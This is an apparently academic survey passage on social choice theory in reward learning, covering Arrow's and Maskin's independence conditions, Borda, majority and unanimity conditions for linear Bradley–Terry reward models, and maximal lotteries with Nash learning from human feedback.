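Under plurality, Trump wins the first scenario with 40% of first places, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes 25% that would otherwise go to Kasich. In the second scenario, Kasich has 60% of first places, and almost any reasonable rule ranks him above Trump. No voter's preference between Kasich and Trump differs between the scenarios, so any such rule that satisfies Arrow's condition must also rank Kasich above Trump in the first. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, just as Kasich and Rubio split 60% of first places.

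Arrow's condition also lets a developer order two responses by asking people about only those two, regardless of which other responses were in the sample. But it forbids the developer from using other comparisons to learn about that pair. Fifty models on a leaderboard make 1,225 pairs, so even 240,000 votes spread evenly would give fewer than 200 per pair, too few to tell a 53–47 split from a tie. Bradley–Terry fitting compensates for sparse data by using results against common opponents, which the condition rules out.

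### What the condition costs

Arrow's condition forces a rule to decide every pair by majority if the rule also treats annotators alike, treats alternatives alike and responds positively to changes in people's preferences. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, derive this from a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May and then give a case where the majority looks wrong. Of 100 voters, 51 rank x first, y second and a hundred other alternatives below them. The other 49 rank y first, then the hundred others, and x last. The majority prefers x, but probably only slightly, while the minority seems to dislike x intensely. Borda puts y far ahead, because each of the 49 gives y a lead of 101 points and each of the 51 gives x a lead of one.

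Peitler and Schlag use a starker example by the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, because x gives them 1,001 toys each and y gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y cures and x does not. Nearly everyone would choose y, so something besides the five preferences between x and y must matter. That could be the toys and the illness themselves rather than the children's opinions of other alternatives, so Peitler and Schlag add, for each of the first four children, an alternative in which that child dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Each child's preferences over these alternatives show how little one extra toy matters compared with staying alive.

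### Inferring strength from position

Annotators who only rank alternatives never report how strong their preferences are, but Maskin argues that their rankings still contain evidence of it. For example, he thinks a Borda reversal like the one between profiles A and B is reasonable, because ranking z between x and y suggests a wider gap between x and y.

To make this precise, he imagines an observer who knows nothing about the three alternatives. A person's utilities for them come from some unknown joint probability distribution, which Maskin assumes is *exchangeable*: swapping the names x, y and z does not change the probabilities. Then

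$$E\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)|\;\big|\;z\text{ between}\,\big] \;>\; E\big[\,|u(x)-u(y)|\;\big|\;z\text{ not between}\,\big].$$

Suppose a person's three utilities are 10, 6 and 1, but the observer doesn't know which belongs to which alternative. The gap between x and y is 9 if z is between them, 4 if z is last, and 5 if z is first. The gap is largest with z in the middle whatever the three numbers are, and because exchangeability makes every assignment of them equally likely, it is also largest on average. Without more information about the distribution, the observer can't tell whether the gap tends to be larger with z first or with z last. It is larger with z first in this example, but with utilities of 10, 3 and 1 it would be larger with z last.

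The inequality implies that a two-place lead reflects a stronger preference on average than a one-place lead, but not that the preference is twice as strong. Equal steps are right if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, because the expected gap between neighbours in the ranking is then constant. If most responses are mediocre and a few are excellent, the top step should count for more. For example, with three independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected gap is 1 between first and second place and ½ between second and third.

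The argument also concerns one person at a time, whereas an aggregation rule has to weigh people against each other. Under Borda, one annotator who ranks x two places above y cancels two who rank y one place above x. Maskin points out that such comparisons between people follow from his axioms jointly, though no single axiom mentions them. Someone who adopted Arrow's condition to exclude these comparisons, as Arrow did, would not want a rule that makes them.

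### The modified condition

Maskin proposes to weaken Arrow's condition just enough to allow the inference. He first suggested such a change in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020). Under *modified independence*, a rule must order x and y the same way in two profiles if every annotator

- ranks x and y the same way in both, and
- ranks the same number of alternatives between them in both.

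Borda satisfies this condition because the number of alternatives between x and y determines how large a lead an annotator gives one over the other. Plurality violates it in the primary example, where it reverses the order of Kasich and Trump even though the 25% of voters who change their ranking never have Rubio between the two. Instant runoff fails in a similar way if the groups of 25% and 35% exchange sizes. In the first scenario, Kasich then has the fewest first places and drops out, and Trump beats Rubio. In the second, Kasich wins in the first round with 60%.

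Maskin concludes that modified independence still prevents spoilers, but he defines a spoiler narrowly. Candidate A spoils the election for B if B beats C when everyone ranks A last, but C beats B when some voters move A to first place and change nothing else. The modified condition rules this out because moving A from last to first never changes how many candidates lie between B and C. Many people use the word more broadly. In profile A, y has a majority of first places and would beat x in a two-way race, but loses to x under Borda once z joins, so supporters of y might well call z a spoiler. The modified condition therefore protects against vote-splitting, but whether it permits other harmful interference depends on how good the inference from position is.

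#### Why the axioms lead to Borda

Condorcet's cycle illustrates the main idea of Maskin's theorem. One third of the annotators rank x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y. A rule that treats all annotators alike and all alternatives alike must rank the three alternatives as tied, because nothing distinguishes them. Two thirds of the annotators rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. By modified independence, x and y also tie in every other profile with those shares and distances. If more than two thirds prefer x by one place and the rest prefer y by two, positive responsiveness puts x ahead. This is how the Borda rule ranks x and y, since their total leads over each other are equal when exactly two thirds prefer x.

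This also explains how Borda avoids the contradiction that ruled out the three-way tie earlier. Arrow's condition required x and y to stay tied in a profile where annotator 2 ranks y, x, z. In that ranking, y is one place above x instead of two, so modified independence does not require another tie.

For other profiles of three alternatives, Maskin shows that every Borda tie between x and y is a mixture of four simple ties like this one. Two further axioms, ranking consistency and continuity, extend the result from the simple ties to their mixtures. His full theorem states that Borda is the only rule to satisfy all seven axioms below. For each axiom, he names a different rule that satisfies the other six:

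| Axiom | What it requires | Rule that fails only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Return a ranking for every profile | Pairwise majority |
| Modified independence | Use only the order of two alternatives and the number between them | Instant runoff |
| Anonymity | Treat annotators alike | Borda with extra weight for some annotators |
| Neutrality | Treat alternatives alike | Borda with bonus points for one alternative |
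| Positive responsiveness | Never lower x against y when x rises against y in someone's ranking, and break any tie in x's favour | A tie among all alternatives |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups all give the same strict ranking, keep its top alternative on top when they combine | A special rule for three alternatives |
| Continuity | Keep a strict order after any small enough change in the shares of annotators | Borda with altered results at certain exact ties |

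Most standard rules satisfy the axioms other than modified independence, so Maskin regards that condition as what distinguishes Borda from them. His proof assumes infinitely many voters. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed rules for three alternatives that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible criteria but differ greatly from Borda. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, however, Gendler (2024) proved that with four or more alternatives, only three rules satisfy unrestricted domain, modified independence, anonymity and neutrality: Borda, Borda with its ranking reversed, and the rule that ranks all alternatives as tied. Adding unanimity leaves only Borda, even with a finite number of voters.

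An older justification for Borda does not depend on any claim about strength of preference. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) sets out the axioms that Peyton Young introduced in 1974. Besides neutrality, they are consistency (if two separate groups each rank a above b, so does the combined group), faithfulness (a single annotator's ranking becomes the result) and what Young calls cancellation (if every pair is evenly split, everything ties). Cancellation adds almost no restriction for a developer with pairwise data, because a rule that uses only win fractions and treats alternatives alike cannot separate them when every fraction is one half. The disagreement is over consistency. Maskin considers it very strong, because together with anonymity and neutrality it already restricts the choice to rules that award points by position.

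### When the alternatives are sampled responses

Maskin defends exchangeability by arguing that a society often chooses its voting rule before it knows what the alternatives will be. This argument carries over surprisingly well to preference learning when a developer draws every response to a prompt independently from the same language model. The labels x, y and z are then arbitrary, so exchangeability holds before anyone reads the responses.

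The number of responses an annotator ranks between x and y is an unreliable guide to the strength of their preference when the responses have different origins. Suppose the developer adds a stock reply, z, which every annotator would rate 5 out of 10. Of 100 annotators, 49 would rate x at 6 and y at 4, while 51 would rate y at 10 and x at 6. The stock reply falls between x and y only for the 49, whose preference is weaker. Borda nevertheless gives their preference more weight and puts x first, with 149 points to 102 for y. Yet y has the higher average rating, 7.06 to 6, and would have won a simple majority vote against x. Responses often differ in origin, since leaderboards compare models from different companies and some training sets mix responses from several models.

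Even when exchangeability holds, it guarantees only that the inference is right on average over many possible sets of responses. For any one prompt, all the annotators see the same set. If comparing responses with z happens to be misleading, it misleads every annotator in the same way, so hiring more annotators does not average out the error.

Near-duplicates are the most likely source of trouble. Suppose z is a copy of y with a typing error. Sixty annotators rank x, y, z and forty rank y, z, x:

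| Alternative | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| y | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| z | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Without the copy, x beats y by 60 to 40. With it, y wins. The forty appear to prefer y strongly because z lies between y and x, but z is there only because it is almost the same as y. If the developer samples 20 slightly worse copies, five supporters in 100 are enough to lift y above x. All of this is compatible with modified independence, and z is not a spoiler in Maskin's sense, since nobody ranks it first. Anyone who reads the responses can see what has gone wrong, but Maskin's imaginary observer can't tell the alternatives apart. (Robustness to approximate clones has to come from a separate correction, such as the weighting by Procaccia and colleagues.)

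Peitler and Schlag weaken Arrow's condition in a different way, which handles this example well. They let a rule use preferences about an unavailable alternative unless it is *comparable* to the rest, meaning that every person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the others. With a few more axioms, this leads to one of the two versions described earlier, which sets each person's worst possible alternative to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up the utilities. In the example with the typing error, x then gets 60 and y gets barely more than 40, because z's position between y and x doesn't widen the gap. So the argument that position reveals strength does not by itself support Borda, because the case for Borda also depends on treating positions as the only admissible evidence.

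Peitler and Schlag's rule, however, requires people to choose between lotteries. Maskin doubts that such choices measure strength of preference, because they also reflect attitudes to risk. He adds that reported utilities give people more room to exaggerate. Ordinary preference datasets contain no lotteries, so a developer would have to collect new data to use the rule.

### How often rankings change

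A rule can fail Arrow's condition in a rare profile or in nearly every one, and a pass-or-fail test treats the two alike. Sana and colleagues therefore measure how far a rule departs from it on a given profile. They remove one alternative, apply the rule again and count the pairs whose order differs from the original ranking. They repeat this for every alternative. With m alternatives, the stability score of rule f on profile P is

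$$\sigma_{\mathrm{IIA}}(f,P)=1-\frac{\text{total number of reversed pairs}}{m\binom{m-1}{2}},$$

where the denominator is the number of reversals if every removal turned the remaining ranking upside down. A score of 0.9 means that removing an alternative reverses 10% of the remaining pairs on average.

The score measures how stable a rule's ranking is when an alternative is removed. In profile A, Borda ranks x first, y second and z third. Removing z reverses x and y, while removing either x or y changes nothing. One of three possible reversals occurs, so the score is 0.67. In profile B, Borda scores 1. A rule can score 1 on a particular profile and still violate Arrow's condition, by reversing a pair when people's preferences about other alternatives change but their preferences between those two do not.

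A second score measures agreement with majorities. M is the share of voters who agree with the collective ranking on the pair where agreement is lowest. The score is M/(1 − M) if M is below one half, and 1 otherwise. In profile A, Borda scores 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, because only 42% of voters agree with placing x above y.

Sana and colleagues computed both scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections from 2012, 2017 and 2022, most of them with six to nine candidates for three or four seats. They compared five rules. Two-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top two candidates, and three-approval does the same for the top three. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, elects candidates who reach a quota, passes their surplus votes on, and eliminates the weakest candidates in turn. The other two rules were Borda and plurality. Renfrewshire Ward 2 had five candidates in 2022, so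 30 reversals were possible:

| Rule | Reversed pairs implied by the score | Stability score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Two-approval | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Three-approval | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

All five rules ranked Cathy McEwan of the Scottish National Party first, and she was also the Condorcet winner. The instability in this table comes from the full rankings, including the places below her. Plurality and the single transferable vote produced identical rankings, but removing candidates affected the two rules differently.

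In the Scottish elections, Borda scored highest more often than any other rule on both measures. It also did well on synthetic elections. The researchers generated these using a model based on Bradley–Terry, with 100 profiles of 1,000 ballots for each setting of the model. Some settings made the candidates about equally strong, and others made one candidate dominant.

These results are evidence against the idea that failing Arrow's condition makes Borda unusually unstable. They don't show that Borda is the most stable rule available, because the comparison omitted rules that follow majority preferences, such as Copeland and Kemeny. When majority preferences form a strict ranking, both of these rules return that ranking, and removing a candidate never changes the order of the others, so both score 1 on both measures. Borda's perfect majority score in Renfrewshire means there was no majority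 cycle there, so unless there was an exact tie, Copeland and Kemeny would have scored higher than Borda on stability.

Elections also differ from annotation data in ways that affect the result. Thousands of voters rank the same short list of candidates, whereas many annotators compare only one pair. Some Scottish voters rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and Sana and colleagues give unranked candidates no points, so their version of Borda partly measures how often a candidate is ranked at all. In Renfrewshire, Labour and the Scottish National Party each ran two candidates, which is a mild form of duplication, but a set of model responses can contain 20 wordings of the same answer. The synthetic profiles are less informative about disagreement because their settings vary how strong the candidates are, not how deeply groups of voters differ. A developer would learn more by computing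 the score on their own data, removing one response or model at a time and refitting.

A high stability score isn't always desirable. A rule that returns the same ranking whatever people prefer scores 1. Sana and colleagues avoid the common description of independence and unanimity as axioms of fairness. They note that in political representation, stability and majority rule can conflict with responding to changes in opinion and representing sizeable minorities.

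### How much welfare is at stake

If the purpose of the ranking is to choose what benefits people most, one can also ask how much benefit Arrow's condition costs. *Distortion* measures the loss from having only rankings when people's underlying utilities matter. It is the total utility of the best alternative divided by the total utility of the one chosen, so 1 means no loss. Delemazure and colleagues apply this to a single pair. Given the true utilities U, the *pairwise distortion* of a rule for x and y is

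$$\frac{\max\{W(x),\,W(y)\}}{W(\text{the one it ranks higher})},$$

where W(a) is everyone's total utility for a. Where several rankings fit the same utilities, the definition takes the worst of them. They use pairwise majority as the benchmark for Arrow's condition and compare it with rules that look at other alternatives too.

#### On average

The experiments used 30 voters and up to 15 alternatives, with 10,000 random profiles for each setting. In the first setting, utilities were uniformly random. In the second, voters and alternatives had random positions on a plane, and voters preferred closer alternatives. The third drew on a dataset in which 95 people rated 16 bars from 1 to 5.

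Pairwise majority lost at most a few per cent on average. Borda and Copeland lost less, and their loss shrank as the number of alternatives grew, so the extra information helped. Plurality lost more than pairwise majority, and adding alternatives increased its loss, because each voter reveals only a favourite. However, Borda lost more on average than pairwise majority when voters and alternatives were placed at random along a line.

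The averages are small partly because of how the simulations generate utilities. If each person's utilities are independent random draws, two alternatives end up with similar total utility in a large group, so choosing the wrong one loses little. The case for using strength of preference is strongest when a majority gains slightly and a minority loses a great deal, as in the hypothetical college-admissions assistant. Independent draws rarely produce that pattern in a large group, and Delemazure and colleagues leave correlated votes to future work.

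#### At worst

For the worst case, they replace utility with distance. Each voter's cost for an alternative is their distance from it, and distortion is the total cost of the chosen alternative divided by the total cost of the better one. Suppose x and y are one unit apart. Half the voters are at y, and the other half are midway between x and y but vote for x, which wins the tie-break. The average cost is 0.75 for x and 0.25 for y, so distortion is 3. Pairwise majority never has a distortion above 3, and other alternatives can't affect its choice between x and y.

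Rules that use other alternatives can do much better or much worse, depending on where those alternatives are. The table gives the worst outcome over all positions of the voters on a line, first with the other alternatives in the most helpful places and then in the least helpful:

| Rule | Helpful places | Unhelpful places | With ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 | 3 to 3 |
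| Copeland | 3 | 3 | 3 to 3 |
| Borda | (m + 1)/(m − 1) | 2m − 1 | 1.22 to 19 |
| Plurality | 3 | No limit | 3 to no limit |

Borda does best when the other alternatives are evenly spaced between x and y, like marks on a ruler, and worst when nearly all of them are in the same place. In an example with ten alternatives, eight are just beside x, on the side facing y. Nine voters stand next to this cluster and rank x ninth and y last. One voter stands almost midway between x and y but slightly closer to y, and so ranks y first, the eight others next, and x last. Borda gives x and y nine points each, so a tie-break can choose y, whose total distance from the voters is 19 times that of x. The one voter's slight preference for y offsets nine strong preferences for x because that voter ranks eight near-duplicates of x between the two.

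Delemazure and colleagues think evenly spaced alternatives are more natural than a single cluster. That seems fair for bars or election candidates, but less so for responses from a language model that keeps giving the same answer in different words. They recommend Borda when the person running the vote can choose the additional alternatives, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's condition when an adversary can choose them. A developer who selects varied responses for annotators to compare is close to the first situation. A public leaderboard may be closer to the second, because competing companies decide which models to enter, and a company could improve its best model's position by entering several slightly worse versions of it.

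## Unanimity, majority and welfare conditions for reward learning

The usual ways of fitting a reward model all fail Arrow's condition, so it can't help a developer choose between them. Researchers who study reward learning therefore mostly test other conditions. Most of these are easier to check because they concern a rule's result on one profile, whereas checking Arrow's requires comparing the rule's results on two.

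### Majority conditions

Three of the conditions require the result to follow the majority's preferences when those are clear. Profile A is a useful test of these conditions because Bradley–Terry fitting produces the ranking x, y, z, while the majority ranking is y, x, z.

| Condition | What it requires | Bradley–Terry in profile A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consistency | If more than half of the annotators have the same favourite, rank it first | Fails, because 53 people have y as their favourite |
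| Condorcet consistency | If there is a Condorcet winner, rank it first | Fails, because y beats x by 58 to 42 and z by 53 to 47 |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences form a ranking, return that ranking | Fails, because it swaps x and y |

An alternative that a majority ranks first is always a Condorcet winner, so any rule that satisfies Condorcet consistency also satisfies majority consistency. Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency do not imply each other. Suppose majorities prefer w to each of x, y and z, but majority preferences among x, y and z form a cycle. There is then no majority ranking, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires w to come first. When there is a majority ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return it, while Condorcet consistency requires only that its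 top alternative come first.

A rule that satisfies pairwise majority consistency, such as Copeland or Kemeny, can violate Arrow's condition only when majorities tie or form a cycle, so pairwise majority consistency preserves part of that condition. It is still open to the objections to majority rule: Maskin would defend putting x first in profile A because 42 people rank it two places above y. Failing the majority conditions therefore counts against Bradley–Terry only for a developer who has already decided that a majority should prevail over a minority with apparently stronger preferences.

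### How a linear reward can overrule everyone

Unanimity is much harder to object to. Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies it when each response has its own free score and annotators compare every pair equally often. Suppose everyone prefers a to b. Then anyone who prefers b to a third response c also prefers a to c, so a does at least as well as b against every other response, and it wins every comparison with b. It therefore has a higher Borda score than b, and so a higher fitted score.

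This argument fails when the score has to be a function of the response's features. Ge and colleagues study *linear* rewards, in which each response c has a list of d numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(c)=\theta_1x_1(c)+\dots+\theta_dx_d(c).$$

The developer can choose only the weights θ. This setup is a simplified picture of a reward model that turns text into an embedding, which training leaves unchanged, and computes a score from it in a final linear step.

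The weights minimise a total loss

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n(a,b)\,\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, and ℓ is a function that penalises scoring b above a. Bradley–Terry fitting uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). Ge and colleagues prove that minimising this total violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency on some profiles if ℓ takes values below ℓ(0) and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. This covers the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, so switching between them doesn't help. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes functions such as max(0, t), for which giving every response a score of zero is already optimal.

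Their counterexample has three responses, a, b and c, and a near-copy of each. In this version with specific numbers, 60% of annotators weight the two features 1 and 4, and the other 40% weight them −1 and 0. Minimising the logistic loss over all 15 pairs of responses gives weights of about 0.22 and 0.09.

| Response | Features | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
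| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. Compared with c, c′ has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The 60% prefer c′ because they care mostly about the second feature, and the 40% prefer it because they dislike the first. The fitted weights are a compromise between the two groups, and they make the loss on the first feature outweigh the gain on the second. The fitted reward also violates pairwise majority consistency, because it differs from the ranking of the 60%, which is the majority ranking.

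(The original proof gives the larger group weights of 1 and 1, which would make that group prefer c to c′. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains an incorrect value and that the theorem survives its correction.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large difference between its scores produces a high loss whichever response scores higher, so disagreement keeps the weights small. The comparisons that are most numerous, or whose responses differ most in their features, then have the most influence on how those small weights are set. In the example, 12 of the 15 comparisons are between responses that are far apart, and only one is between c and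 c′.

The effect can occur with a single annotator if the developer limits the weights directly. Suppose the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, and the responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator ranks the third response just above the second. If the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that separates the first response from the other two. The third response then falls below the second.

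### A rule that satisfies both conditions

Replacing each pair's answers with one majority label restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. However, Ge and colleagues prove that every rule whose output must be linear and that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity on some profile. They construct a case in which no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one majority preference. Some other profile has the same majorities, but everyone in it shares the reversed preference. The rule gives the same output for both profiles because it ignores the size of each majority, so it violates unanimity on the second.

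They propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity). The rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it puts first the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills each lower place in the same way, keeping the places already filled. On the six responses above, it returns the ranking of the 60%.

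The rule satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also guarantees that the top response stays on top if an annotator moves it up. It fails *separability*, which requires that if a rule gives two groups the same ranking separately, it also gives that ranking when the groups are combined. Kemeny's rule, when restricted to linear rewards, satisfies separability but fails unanimity.

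Two assumptions limit the rule's use. Ge and colleagues assume that a linear reward can represent each annotator's ranking exactly, which guarantees that at least one ranking respects all unanimous preferences. The rule also requires the developer to know which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample, but even if 50 sampled annotators agree, one of the next thousand may not. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes unlikely as the number of raters grows, and they apply the condition to a few written principles instead of to a large group of raters. If response A is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than response B, a developer who trains on those three principles would want A to score higher.

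### Richer rewards and better data

These failures can persist even when the reward is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of the features, whatever limit the developer places on the degree. Their example uses only two features and three annotators, but the number of responses grows with the degree D as D(D + 1) + 2, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for unanimity when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights.

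In these theorems, whether unanimity can fail depends on how flexible the reward is relative to the number of responses. For any fixed polynomial degree, enough carefully placed responses produce a violation, but a reward that can score all of those responses independently satisfies unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues give the threshold for linear rewards. If the responses have no special alignment, a linear reward with d features can rank any d + 1 of them in any order. A linear reward on a 768-feature embedding could therefore rank the handful of responses to one prompt in any order, but the same weights must also rank the responses to thousands of other prompts.

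Making the reward model more flexible doesn't fix the majority conditions, which Bradley–Terry fails in profile A even with unconstrained scores. It can't remove majority cycles either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the representation becomes richer. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, and it can grow as the model distinguishes more responses, because more cycles can appear among them.

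The paper's example is Condorcet's cycle of three responses. A representation that merges the first and third responses has to score them equally. A richer one distinguishes all three, but the best fit still scores them equally because of the cycle, so the error is the same. The paper concludes that an intermediate representation can be best, and reports that one was in several datasets. That result must come from limits on the scores or from the training procedure, because a richer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one.

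#### Comparing in every direction

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the choice of comparisons can restore unanimity. They assume a linear reward, and comparisons that cover every direction in the feature space evenly and all have the same length. A short calculation for the logistic loss shows why this works. Let u be the difference in features between two compared responses, and let vᵢ be annotator i's weights, scaled to length 1. The average loss is then

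$$E_u\Big[\log\big(2\cosh(\tfrac12\,\theta\cdot u)\big)\Big]-\tfrac{c}{2}\,\theta\cdot\bar v,$$

where v̄ is the average of the vᵢ and c is a positive constant. Because u is equally likely to point in any direction, the first term depends only on the length of θ. The best θ therefore points in the same direction as v̄. If every annotator likes a certain change in the features, their average does too, so the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the training data.

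The same calculation shows why pairwise majority consistency still fails. If 60% of annotators have weights v₁ and 40% have v₂, the majority always agrees with v₁, but the fitted weights point towards 0.6v₁ + 0.4v₂.

Real comparisons are far from even, so the result is a reason to balance the data but doesn't guarantee unanimity for an existing dataset.

### How much slack a linear reward needs

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given, and measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the conditions. They add an adjustment, or *slack*, to each response's score:

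$$r(c)=\theta\cdot x(c)+\varepsilon_c.$$

They then minimize the total slack, Σ|ε_c|, while requiring every majority preference, including the unanimous ones, to hold by at least a margin η. They break any cycles among the majority preferences by dropping enough non-unanimous ones. They also keep each weight between −1 and 1, since large weights could otherwise make the slack look negligible. Linear programming solves the problem, and with slack included, the resulting scores satisfy unanimity and all three majority conditions.

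For m responses, the total slack never needs to exceed η⌊m²/4⌋, and in some cases it must be at least half of that. The upper bound comes from setting every weight to zero and using slack alone to space the scores η apart. A small total is not informative by itself, because a developer can make it as small as they like by choosing a small margin η.

Their main experiment used the Habermas Machine Deliberation dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 groups and represented each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features. With η = 0.00001, the smallest total slack was about 0.002. Spacing the four statements in every group by slack alone would take up to 0.02, so the linear part reduced the slack needed by roughly nine tenths.

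Slack exists only for responses in the data, so a developer who wants to score new responses can use only the linear part. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. The table shows how often the linear part of each method reversed a preference:

| Method | All preferences | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
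| Smallest total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The 16.12% reduction reported in the paper is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the second program removed 92% of the violations. The comparison favours the new methods because they are fitted directly to the majority's preferences, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to the size of each majority. The researchers also counted violations on the same preferences they used for fitting, so the results don't show whether the advantage carries over to new statements. The 2.24% figure may be the most useful for a developer. It suggests that linear Bradley–Terry fitting does reverse unanimous preferences in real data, though not often, at least when only five people have to agree.

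### The reply from single labels

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many conditions. They answer with the single-label argument described earlier, which they apply to pairwise majority consistency as well as Condorcet consistency.

The result depends on how one defines a majority. Xiao and colleagues define the win fraction as a share of the labels in the data. With one label per pair, it is always 0 or 1, so one person counts as a majority. If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the recorded majority ranking is that person's ranking. For profile A, this method would put y first 53% of the time, x first 42% of the time and z first 5% of the time. It would satisfy pairwise majority consistency every time, even when the annotator was one of the five people who like z best.

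With a different annotator for each pair, x is more likely than y to win both its comparisons, as an earlier calculation showed. Taking majority labels from small groups helps only slowly:

| Labels per pair | x wins both its comparisons | y wins both its comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 35% | 36% |

Even with five labels per pair, the true Condorcet winner has only a slight advantage. A developer would need about 100 labels to identify the majority with 95% probability for the 58–42 split between y and x, and about 750 for the 53–47 split between y and z. Few preference datasets have close to this many labels per pair.

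The result also assumes that each response's score can vary independently of the others. If the reward is linear instead, Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that using majority labels can make the learned reward violate unanimity. The reply based on single labels therefore seems unlikely to explain why RLHF works in practice. A simpler explanation is that most annotators agree on many comparisons, where nearly every reasonable rule gives the same result.

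### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another way to satisfy the majority conditions is to give up on a single score. A language model doesn't need a ranking, because it can produce different responses with different probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* therefore recommends *maximal lotteries*, a rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s.

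Let the margin of a over b be M(a, b) = p(a, b) − p(b, a). A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,\pi'(b)\,M(a,b)\ge 0.$$

If one draws a response from π and another from any other lottery, then asks a random annotator to choose between them, the response from π is at least as likely to win. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery π exists, because the condition describes the best strategy in a symmetric two-player game.

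If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with probability 1, so the lottery always returns y in profile A. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-voter example, the margins are 1 vote for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A, so the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11 respectively.

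*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards this lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It then trains the language model to maximize its win rate against its toughest opponent. Since M(a, b) = 2p(a, b) − 1 when nobody is indifferent, the best strategy for win rates is also a maximal lottery. A trained model only approximates this lottery, because the preference model makes errors and training doesn't find the exact solution.

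#### Which independence properties survive

*Jackpot!* describes maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". Other alternatives can still affect the probabilities of A and B. In the 23-voter example, B has a probability of 64%, more than twice that of A. If every voter moves C to the bottom, A becomes the Condorcet winner and B's probability falls to zero, although nobody has changed their preference between A and B.

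The independence condition applies to comparisons between whole lotteries. Whether society prefers π to π′ depends only on preferences among the alternatives with positive probability under at least one of them. This resembles Arrow's condition with lotteries in place of alternatives. It is compatible only with a weaker form of his other conditions, because these collective preferences can still form a cycle. The method does guarantee that there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats.

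Maximal lotteries have two kinds of stability that matter more to a developer. Deleting an alternative that the lottery never picks leaves the lottery maximal, since it still does at least as well as every remaining opponent. Deleting z from profile A therefore doesn't change the result, whereas under Borda it changes the winner from x to y. Maximal lotteries also have the protection against exact copies mentioned earlier.

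### Worst-case welfare

The case for Nash learning so far depends on wanting the majority to prevail. A welfare argument doesn't need this assumption. It is based on how much total utility a method can lose in the worst case, measured by the distortion ratio from the previous section. With perfectly consistent annotators, following the majority has unbounded distortion. For example, if 51% of people slightly prefer x and 49% strongly prefer y, the ratio grows without limit as the slight preference shrinks.

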